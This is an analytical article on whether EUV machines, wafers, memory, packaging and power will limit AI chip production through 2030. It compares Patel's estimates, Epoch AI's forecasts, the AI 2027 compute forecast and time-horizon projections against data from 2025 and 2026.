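Even with enough EUV machines, chipmakers might not be able to make 200 gigawatts of chips. That output would take about 920,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and another 100,000 at 5 nanometres. If world capacity at 7 nanometres and below grows as SEMI forecast until 2028 and by 10 percent a year after that, AI chips would need about 60 percent of it in 2030.

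Memory would be harder to supply. Two hundred gigawatts would need about 2.8 million DRAM wafers a month for AI accelerators alone. Patel thinks the memory makers may get to a million wafers a month. If he means a million each, the accelerators would use almost all the DRAM wafers that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could make.

Chipmakers also have to start constructing new fabs well before ASML delivers the machines. The Korea Times reports that Samsung planned to break ground on its first Yongin fab in late October 2026 and begin operations there in 2029. A similar fab for machines arriving in 2030 would have to be under construction by about 2027.

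Money may be the hardest limit, because AI companies could run out of cash or willing lenders long before they had used every EUV machine. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, so adding 200 gigawatts in a single year would cost $10 trillion. He puts spending across the whole supply chain in 2026 at about $1 trillion.

Three and a half EUV machines cost about $1.2 billion, only 2.4 percent of the price of the gigawatt of computing they can make chips for each year. AI companies could therefore pay much more for EUV capacity than they do now. Dylan Patel suggests that someone could offer ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then sell that right at a profit when the shortage became obvious. He doubts ASML would agree. His interviewer, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the offer would at least show ASML how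 much customers wanted the machines.

### Making AI chips in older fabs

The host also questioned whether a shortage of EUV machines would limit the supply of AI chips at all. Data-centre developers had found ways around earlier shortages, for example by installing gas turbines when they couldn't get enough power from the grid. He suggested that chipmakers could go back to the 7-nanometre process and use DUV machines, which can print fine patterns with repeated exposures.

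He compared Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, with a Blackwell chip. With 16-bit numbers, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second and the Blackwell chip a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could also use in a new 7-nanometre chip. The host guessed that fabs could make about 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. Even if each wafer provided half as much computing, he thought this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

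His own numbers lead to a smaller gain. At 150,000 wafers a month, fabs would make 1.8 million a year. At Rubin's rate of 55,000 3-nanometre wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for 33 gigawatts, or the equivalent of 16 after the 50 percent reduction.

Patel replied that raw arithmetic speed is a poor way to compare the chips. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers and later chips for 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, which allow faster calculation. A new 7-nanometre chip could use the smaller formats too. Patel thinks moving data is a bigger obstacle, because large models run on many chips at once and data moves much more slowly with each step away from the chip.

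| Where the data move | Approximate speed | Time to move one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a chip | Tens of terabytes a second | Less than 0.1 milliseconds |
| Between chips in a rack | 1 terabyte a second | 1 millisecond |
| Between racks | 100 gigabytes a second | 10 milliseconds |

A 7-nanometre chip has room for fewer circuits, so developers would have to split a model across more chips and send more data over the slower links between them. The chips would spend more time waiting for data, so performance would fall by more than the difference in arithmetic speed.

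Patel's example was Blackwell's 20-fold advantage over Hopper on some tasks. Both generations use the same process node, so the example also supports the host's argument by showing how much a designer can gain without a newer process. Patel accepted that some of these improvements would work at 7 nanometres but said that others in Rubin wouldn't.

Patel said designers could avoid some of the slow links by putting more old dies into one package, as Huawei had already done with two dies in its Ascend chips. Tesla went further with Dojo, which joined 25 chips in a unit the size of a wafer. But Dojo had no HBM and suited image-recognition networks better than transformers, the type of network used in language models. Larger packages are also limited by cooling, memory bandwidth and networking.

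Patel added that anything packaging can do for 7-nanometre chips it can probably also do for 3-nanometre chips. That matters if buyers can choose between them. But if EUV machines limit supply, the older chips would add to all the 3-nanometre chips that fabs can make, and even a much weaker chip could be worth buying. Patel conceded that demand for computing might become strong enough for buyers to want the older chips despite their higher cost and power use.

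Supply is a more serious problem for the host's idea. Existing 7-nanometre fabs make other products, and new ones would take years to build and would need DUV machines. According to The Korea Times, ASML's October warning about unmet demand covered immersion DUV machines as well as EUV.

Using DUV for newer chips would take far more machine time. A 3-nanometre wafer now goes through about 50 DUV passes and 20 EUV passes. If a fab could replace each EUV pass with three DUV passes, the wafer would need about 110 DUV passes, more than twice as many as now. Each additional pass also has to line up with the others, which makes defects more likely.

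Accelerators made in older fabs would still need HBM, which requires EUV machines to make. Older fabs could provide useful extra computing, but the gain would be about 8 percent of Patel's limit, based on the host's figures.

### New designs and new light sources

Better chip designs can get more computing out of the same number of EUV passes. If they double computing per gigawatt every two years, 100 gigawatts of chips made in 2030 will do as much computing as 400 gigawatts of Rubin chips from 2026. A limit on gigawatts therefore restricts computing much less.

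Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would provide more bits per wafer, but Patel argues that bandwidth per wafer matters more to designers. The extra memory wouldn't help much because it would take too long to read.

A few companies want to replace ASML's light source with a particle accelerator that produces EUV light or X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength. Patel thinks this could eventually disrupt the industry, but the accelerators are huge and complicated. He considers it very unlikely that anyone will have a simple, mass-producible replacement for EUV by 2030.

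### What OpenAI and Musk want to build

Patel says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add 52 gigawatts a year by the end of the decade, or one a week. OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025, and Patel expects it to have 10 to 12 by the end of 2027.

Fifty-two gigawatts would take the yearly output of about 176 EUV machines, a quarter of Patel's 700. He calls that share reasonable because he expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell chips deployed in 2026. But the 2026 figure is a share of AI chips, while the 2030 figure is a share of everything that EUV machines could print, including chips for phones and PCs. If AI chips amount to 95 to 145 gigawatts in 2030, OpenAI would need between 36 and 55 percent of them. At $50 billion a gigawatt, deploying 52 gigawatts a year would cost $2.6 trillion a year.

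Patel says Musk wants to add 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year in space by 2028 or 2029. Making the chips for this would take about 340 EUV machines. In the main case, chipmakers will have received about 425 by the start of 2028 and 535 by the start of 2029, so Musk would need 80 percent of the world's EUV capacity in 2028 or 63 percent in 2029. Building his own fab, Terafab, wouldn't avoid this limit, because it would also have to get its EUV machines from ASML.

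Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. The three companies' needs plus Musk's 100 gigawatts come to 256 gigawatts a year, more than the 207 gigawatts of chips that 700 machines could print even if they made only AI chips.

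## Epoch AI's forecast of training compute in 2030

A ceiling on yearly chip output doesn't directly limit the size of the largest AI model, because one training run uses only a small part of the chips in service. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study Epoch AI published in August 2024, estimated that a training run could use up to 2e29 FLOP by 2030. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much.

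The computing used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or latency (unavoidable delays in the calculation) would make it technically impossible to sustain that growth. It left open whether companies would pay for such runs. Since then, the supply of AI chips has grown about as fast as Epoch AI assumed, or faster. Its weakest assumption seems to be the share of that supply that one developer would use for a single run.

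### From chip production to the largest run

Epoch AI based its forecast of chip production on packaging and HBM, the scarcest inputs in 2024. TSMC planned to more than double its CoWoS packaging capacity that year and then add 60 percent a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow 60 percent a year, while an analyst firm expected 45 percent growth in output. Epoch AI also used demand forecasts from TSMC and AMD. After allowing for rising prices, it calculated that TSMC's forecast for AI servers implied 35 percent more chips a year and AMD's forecast for data-centre chips implied 60 percent more. From these figures, Epoch AI assumed that the output of AI processor dies would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year until 2030.

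Epoch AI reported that the supply of wafers had no significant effect on its forecast. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 needed about 71,000 wafers, or 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre output. Epoch AI expected the output of advanced wafers to grow by 5 to 20 percent a year and AI chips to take about a fifth of them, which came to between 2 million and 7.4 million wafers for AI by 2030.

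Epoch AI forecast chip supply by taking growth rates from companies' plans for the next few years and extending them to 2030. The time it takes to build a fab therefore played almost no part in the forecast, although a fab begun in 2024 would reach high output only between 2027 and 2029.

It then assumed that new chips would get 44 percent faster each year. Combined with the growth in dies, this means that the computing capacity made in a year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. (Some of that may count the same silicon twice, since newer chips contain more dies.)

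The last step was to estimate the share of all chips in use that could go to one training run. Google had the largest stock in early 2024, about a third of the world total. Epoch AI assumed that the leading developer would use 80 percent of its chips for training. That figure follows if serving last year's model takes as much computing as training it did, and training has since grown fourfold. One run would then use 80 percent of a third, or about 26 percent, of all chips in use.

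The table shows a simplified version of the calculation, with values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI used probability distributions and got a similar result.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| AI chips in use at the start of 2024 | 2.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Made in 2024 | 2 million |
| Yearly growth in output: 60% more dies, each 44% faster | 2.3-fold |
| Chips in use in mid-2030 | About 350 million |
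| One run's share, 26% | About 90 million |

Epoch AI's own median was 100 million H100-equivalents. An H100 can do 2e15 8-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI assumed that chips in a large run average 40 percent of their top speed. At that rate, 100 million of them would perform 9e29 FLOP in about 130 days.

Epoch AI's forecast ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. It also considered a hypothetical maximum, like Patel's 200-gigawatt ceiling, in which TSMC used its 5-nanometre and newer nodes only for AI chips. This raised the possible training run to between 1e30 and 2e31 FLOP.

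### Why Epoch AI expected power to run out first

| Limit | What Epoch AI estimated for 2030 | Largest possible run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one run | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | The shortest time each training step can take | 3e30 to 1e32 |

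Epoch AI judged that each range had an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. A training run has to stay within all four limits, so the overall forecast of 2e29 was lower than the 9e29 that chips alone would allow.

Epoch AI expected the power capacity of all US data centres to grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other computing would use 60, leaving 30 for AI, and a single training run using 26 percent of AI's capacity would have about 8 gigawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6, even with chips four times as efficient as the H100, 8-bit arithmetic, and training three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B. Power would therefore be barely sufficient for that run, while the median forecast for chips would allow a run four or five times as large.

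The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and fourfold annual growth from that level would also give 2e29 FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI concluded that the trend could just about continue until then.

The ranges for the power and chip limits mostly overlap, so either could be the lower one. Epoch AI even thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants, and gas and solar plants take under two years to build. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and US projects were waiting five years on average for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore assumed, conservatively, that the power supply wouldn't grow faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast.

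### How the assumptions compare with 2025 and 2026

| Input | Assumed in 2024 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 30 to 100% growth a year | About 87% in 2025 |
| HBM | 45 to 60% growth a year | Sales up 94% in 2025 |
| Advanced wafers | 5 to 20% growth a year | Perhaps 25 to 30% a year, 2024 to 2025 |
| AI's share of those wafers | About 20% | About 12% at 3 to 5 nanometres in 2025; just under 60% at N3 in 2026 |
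| AI computing capacity made | 1.9- to 2.9-fold growth a year | About 2.5-fold since 2024 |

The last row is the best overall test, because it includes everything that affects chip output. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported growth of 2.5-fold a year, which is in the upper half of its 2024 range. There are signs that growth has slowed further, but they aren't statistically significant. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July, so buyers may also have been waiting for them.

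The figure for wafers is the least reliable. It compares TSMC's output in late 2023 with Epoch AI's estimate for the year to August 2025, and both numbers rely on guesses about wafer prices. Some of the growth probably came from using existing fabs more fully. HBM sales are measured in dollars, so their growth includes price increases.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The simplified calculation above gives only 9 million. It is lower partly because its starting point counts Nvidia's H100s in 2024 but no new chips from Google, Amazon or AMD.

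All the inputs grew at least roughly as fast as expected, but demand grew faster. Epoch AI was right about packaging, which its *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. It was also right to worry about HBM. Before the steepest price rises of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that memory had grown from 52 percent of the main designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent by the end of 2025.

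Epoch AI's forecast underestimated the risk of a wafer shortage. Epoch AI mentioned that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's newest nodes, as Apple had when it took about 90 percent of 3-nanometre output in 2023, but left that possibility out of its main forecast. The forecast also treated 3- and 5-nanometre wafers as one pool, so it couldn't show a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers alone.

AI's power use has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its 2024 forecast allowed 30 gigawatts for AI in the United States in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide was already using tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to New York State, whose peak demand is about 31 gigawatts. Power use therefore reached roughly the forecast level about four years early, although this loosely compares a worldwide figure with a US one. OpenAI alone expects to have at least 10 gigawatts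 in 2027, more than the 8 gigawatts Epoch AI thought the largest training run could draw in 2030.

Chips and memory were therefore probably scarcer than power for the AI industry as a whole in 2026, the reverse of what Epoch AI expected. The evidence is indirect, because power shortages still delay individual data centres and nobody has measured how much computing each shortage prevented. It also does not show which limit a training run in 2030 would reach first, and no known run has come near either limit.

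### How one run can outgrow the supply of chips

In 2025 Epoch AI returned to the subject in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI mostly extended existing trends and looked for reasons they might break. It expected the largest models of 2030 to take 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. Limited chip supply might prevent this, as might limited energy, a loss of investor confidence, or tighter regulation.

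The report projected that training compute would grow four- to fivefold a year, while the world's installed AI computing capacity would grow only 2.3-fold. Training compute can grow faster than capacity for a while because the largest runs used only about 2.5 percent of that capacity, which leaves room for their share to rise. If capacity grows 2.3-fold in a year and one run's share doubles, the compute used in that run grows 4.6-fold.

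This share is about a tenth of the 26 percent in the 2024 forecast. Developers had less computing than Epoch AI had assumed, and they used less of it for any one model. OpenAI, probably the largest user at the end of 2025, had 10 to 15 percent of the computing in operation. Google owned more chips, but about half of them served its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing had gone to experiments rather than final training runs.

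If one run's share stayed at 2.5 percent, the chip supply in the 2024 forecast would support a run of only about 9e28 FLOP in 2030, less than half of 2e29. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would therefore require a larger share, unless chip production grows much faster. The table shows how many years the share would take to rise from 2.5 to 26 percent.

| Growth of the largest run | If capacity grows 2.3-fold a year | If capacity grows threefold a year |
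|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 4.2 years | 8.1 years |
| Fivefold a year | 3.0 years | 4.6 years |

Counting from 2025, the share would reach 26 percent between 2028 and 2033. A developer could raise it further by buying a larger part of the world's chips or pausing other work, but the share can't pass 100 percent. After that, runs could grow only as fast as capacity, unless developers used the chips better or trained for longer. Epoch AI thought runs were unlikely to last more than a year, because developers would want to start again with better methods.

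The same limit applies to a developer's total computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing quadrupled that year while the world's tripled. If two companies start with 20 percent and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, they have 40 percent after about two and a half years and over 80 percent after five.

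Once they have taken most of the supply, fourfold growth requires chipmakers and data-centre owners to expand at the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even without that acceleration, progress would continue because the stock of chips would still grow.

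This growth in share continued in 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while the computing capacity sold worldwide is growing 2.5-fold. Part of the extra spending bought no extra computing, because the price of an hour's use of an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

### The Safety Report's judgement on chips

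The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment written for governments, judged that limits on chip production were unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates before 2030. This is compatible with the shortages of 2026, because a developer can give its largest run priority while its users and researchers have too little computing power.

If the world stopped increasing its output of AI computing after 2026, a six-month training run of 2e29 FLOP would need slightly over a tenth of the computing installed by the end of 2029. Buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so 2.5-fold growth gives roughly 33 million in 2026. At that yearly rate, the total would reach about 150 million by the end of 2029 if owners retired none, and the run would need about 16 million of them.

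So the judgement holds even under a severe chip shortage, if some developer can afford the run and is willing to give it four times the share of chips that one run took in 2025. Chip supply could still slow AI before 2030, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving their models.

Leading companies no longer publish the training compute of their models, and Epoch AI has had little data on those models since early 2025, so it is hard to check whether training runs are still growing at the old rate. Epoch AI now puts the growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, which is ten times the size of the largest runs of 2024 and well ahead of a trend of fourfold growth a year.

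### Longer lead times at larger scale

Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* covers the delays that the 2024 chip model left out. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. A small developer can rent chips within days, but a very large one has to wait for suppliers to build what it needs.

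| What the developer needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| More equipment in existing fabs | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

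The lead time rises by four to five years from $30 million to $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps, or about a year per step. Near the end of the article, however, Epoch AI says the lead time rises by eight months per step and that four months would also be plausible. A year per step is therefore at the high end of its own figures.

Epoch AI thinks lead times matter because investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one. The longer each round takes, the later the next one starts. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects it to take until about 2035 because the delays add up.

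This slowdown hasn't appeared so far. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Buyers have also signed memory contracts that run to 2031, so at least some of them are committing to new spending before they see the returns on the previous round.

The lead times look about right. Four to five years for a new fab is consistent with TSMC's three to five years for construction and ramp-up, once permits and planning are added. But developers share fabs, so their combined demand can require new buildings long before any one of them invests $300 billion. That happened in 2026, when TSMC and the memory makers ran out of cleanroom space for more equipment.

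The estimate applies to a developer's total computing, and training runs can grow faster for a time. In 2025 Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. After that, training runs would grow only as fast as the developer's total computing.

If training compute grows fivefold a year for one or two years after Grok 4, the largest run will use 2.5e27 to 1.25e28 FLOP. If spending on computing then grows 2.2-fold a year and each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, the largest run in mid-2030 would use between 1.7e29 and 2.9e29 FLOP, close to the 2024 forecast. If longer lead times cut the growth in spending to 1.5-fold a year, that run would use between 4e28 and 9e28 FLOP.

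## How AI 2027 and later timeline forecasts treat chip supply

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. Most of these forecasts include an assumption about the supply of computing, because developers need chips for training and experiments. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of the year. The scenario's chip forecast could leave out new fabs with little loss of accuracy, because a fab begun in 2025 would make few chips by the end of 2027. The group's later forecasts run into the 2030s, when new fabs matter much more.

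### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. He attributed this to 1.65-fold yearly growth in the total area of AI chips made and 1.35-fold yearly growth in computing per unit of area. Measuring production by area avoids counting the same silicon twice.

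| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Computing per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing made, H100-equivalents | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at year's end, H100-equivalents | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The figure of 2.4 for 2027 includes a small increase for chips that AI helps to design. Without it, the figure would be 2.2 and output in 2027 would be 55 million, so the total depends little on the AI progress the scenario describes.

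Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production. TSMC had announced packaging growth of 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand for HBM. Dean thought raw capacity for both would grow faster, doubling each year. He divided this growth by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gave roughly 1.65-fold a year.

Dean expected wafers to limit the supply of AI chips only after 2027. He estimated that AI accelerators had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre capacity in 2023, when some lines were reportedly running at only 70 percent. He wrote that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent of this capacity by 2027, without counting any new lines. (Four doublings from 3 percent actually give 48 percent, or 27 percent if capacity grows by 15 percent a year, as he expected.)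 After 2027, he expected growth in chip area to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

Dean also expected each of the top two or three developers to increase its share of total AI computing from 5–10 percent in early 2025 to 15–20 percent at the end of 2027. The leader's computing would then grow about 3.4-fold a year.

### How the forecast compares with 2025 and 2026

Dean projected a total of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, which was close to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million, a figure from early January according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI later raised its estimate to about 20 million.

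Production in 2026 seems to be ahead of the forecast. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, buyers would add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Dean's 25 million. The stock would reach 53 million instead of 40 million, and output would have to grow only 1.4-fold in 2027 for the stock to reach 100 million. Shipments were still rising quickly in the autumn. Epoch AI estimated in November that the Google TPUs shipped by the chip designer Broadcom in the third quarter had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice as much as those shipped in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and newer models accounted for the rest of the increase.

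The leading developers' share of AI computing is growing faster than Dean expected. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which suggests about fourfold growth in computing that year. OpenAI would then have 8 to 12 million H100-equivalents, or 15 to 23 percent of a world stock of 53 million. Dean expected the leader to reach that share a year later.

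His packaging and memory figures were also about right. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold in 2025, and HBM sales rose by 94 percent.

Dean's forecast had AI's share of 3- to 5-nanometre logic doubling twice from 3 percent to reach 12 percent in 2025, exactly what Epoch AI later estimated. But because Dean added the 3- and 5-nanometre nodes together, he missed the shortage at 3 nanometres, as Epoch AI had in 2024. So far the mistake hasn't made his total too high, partly because many of the chips sold in 2026 still used 5-nanometre wafers.

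### Why new fabs hardly matter before 2028

A fab takes three to five years to build and ramp up. One started in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, would reach high output between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2030. But a chip that ships at the end of 2027 needs a logic die made by about September, so a fab started after the scenario was published could not change its totals much.

The existing fabs also had enough capacity. At about 28 H100s per wafer, the 25 million H100-sized chips in Dean's forecast for 2027 would take about 890,000 wafers, roughly 27 percent of what the world made at 3 to 5 nanometres in the year to August 2025. AI companies could get those wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. A forecaster looking two or three years ahead needs to know how fast packaging and memory can expand and which nodes the new chips use, but can treat the number of fabs as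 fixed.

Extending the earlier trend to later years causes large errors. Dean projected that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If chip area kept growing 1.65-fold a year from then, the stock would reach about 1.2 billion by the end of 2030. At his lower rate of 1.25-fold, it would reach about 660 million, so the earlier trend overstates the stock by 80 percent after three years.

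A fab begun in 2026 should reach high output between 2029 and 2031, so by 2030 construction decisions made in 2026 also affect chip supply. Many timeline forecasts now put much of their probability in these years or later. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 and a 10 percent chance of dates after 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects faster progress, still gave a 6 percent chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

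### Computing in the AI Futures Project's later models

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind *AI 2027*. It estimates when AI will be able to do all of a leading developer's coding and how quickly AI will then improve. The model combines training computing and software efficiency into one quantity, called effective compute, and estimates how much each milestone needs.

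The model takes the future growth of the leading developer's computing and staff as an input. The group expects this growth to slow and mentions limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment as possible reasons. But the model doesn't simulate fabs or their machines, so a surge in demand can't lead to more of them. It has an assumed slowdown but no explicit supply limit, whereas Epoch AI's 2025 report continues existing trends.

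With Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a "superhuman coder" (a milestone slightly beyond full coding automation) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group gave rough estimates of what caused the change.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| New settings, mostly for the trend in coding tasks | About 1 year |
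| Slower growth of computing and staff | About 1 year |
| Software progress now depends on computing for experiments | About 1 year |

Slower chip growth accounts for only part of the one-year item, which also covers staff. The last row probably matters more for chip supply, because it makes software progress depend on chips too. In the older model, AI researchers could keep improving software no matter how few chips they had for experiments.

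*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the forecasting model in August. It added two ways to predict when AI will automate coding, one based on how much AI already speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. It also added a simulation of the leading AI model's training run, which can be used to estimate the effect of a policy that reduces computing. But it kept the computing inputs from December 2025. Halstead called these inputs "somewhat rough" and said he now expected more investment in AI than he had in December. Since then, TSMC and ASML have raised their plans for 2027 and 2028, and chipmakers have run short of cleanrooms, so new inputs could be higher in some years and lower in others.

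Halstead gives a 60 percent chance that AI will automate coding by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. New fabs could matter to his forecast because the remaining 40 percent falls after January 2030, when fabs not yet under construction in 2026 could be running. They matter less to Kokotajlo's forecast, in which coding automation could arrive in mid-2027. He based that date on an estimate that actual progress was moving at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

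*AI 2040* is the AI Futures Project's newest scenario, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't intervene. That is just late enough for new fabs to affect the chip supply, though most of the chips would still come from fabs begun before 2027.

### A forecast with an explicit limit

The AI Futures Project is also preparing a new compute forecast with an explicit supply limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws on it. *Compute Forecast* projects that the growth of AI computing will slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines. A draft of the page gave the AI Futures Project's new estimate as 300 gigawatts by 2030, about a third less than the 435 gigawatts that the published page attributes to the 2025 forecast. Europe 2031 extended the new estimate by a year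 to get 373 gigawatts for 2031.

The 1.25-fold rate applies to gigawatts, so computing would grow faster. In Dean's forecast, the power needed per H100-equivalent falls between 2025 and 2027, allowing about 17 percent more computing per gigawatt each year. At that pace, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.46-fold growth in computing.

Europe 2031 checked its total against Patel's estimate of EUV capacity. It calculated that the world's EUV machines could print 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031, or 390 to 430 gigawatts if they spent half their time on AI chips. ASML's latest plans give a similar total of about 880 gigawatts, if shipments level off at 110 machines a year and each machine runs at the speed Patel assumed.

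The forecast therefore depends on the share of EUV capacity used for AI chips. About 30 gigawatts were already running at the start of 2026, so chipmakers would have to add about 343 more. That would take 39 to 44 percent of all EUV capacity over the six years. Enverus, an energy analytics company, estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV passes in 2025 and expects about 30 percent by 2030. At 30 percent, the machines would print enough chips for 234 to 261 gigawatts over the period, well short of the 343 needed.

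However, Enverus seems to expect too little growth. In its main case, the industry makes 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, but the 33 million H100-equivalents that buyers may add in 2026 would already need about 23 gigawatts at Dean's figure of 700 watts each. AI's share of EUV capacity is more likely to rise well above 30 percent if AI companies keep outbidding phone makers.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

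*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) directly estimates how slower growth in computing would affect AI's abilities. It measures those abilities by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

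In their model, the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing, and better ideas may get harder to find over time. If training and experiments both grow in step with a developer's total research computing, the result is a simple proportion:

> growth rate of time horizon = ε × (1 + *r*) × growth rate of research computing

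Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computing rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same, and *r* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each extra 1 percent of computing used in experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. With these values, the multiplier is 0.89. If computing grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold. If computing only doubles each year, which is half the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon grows about 1.8-fold.

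The proportion holds only if ε stays constant as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided computing between model size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, which may mean that returns diminish. Because of this, and because they tested only two model families, they don't treat the result as decisive.

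They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs, as reported in September 2025. In that forecast, computing grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50 percent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50 percent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80 percent reliability | 7 years |
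| One-week tasks, 50 percent reliability, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

A slowdown in compute growth around 2028 would delay harder milestones more, because AI would reach them later, after more years of slow growth. It would therefore have little effect on the early part of a timeline forecast but push the later part further out.

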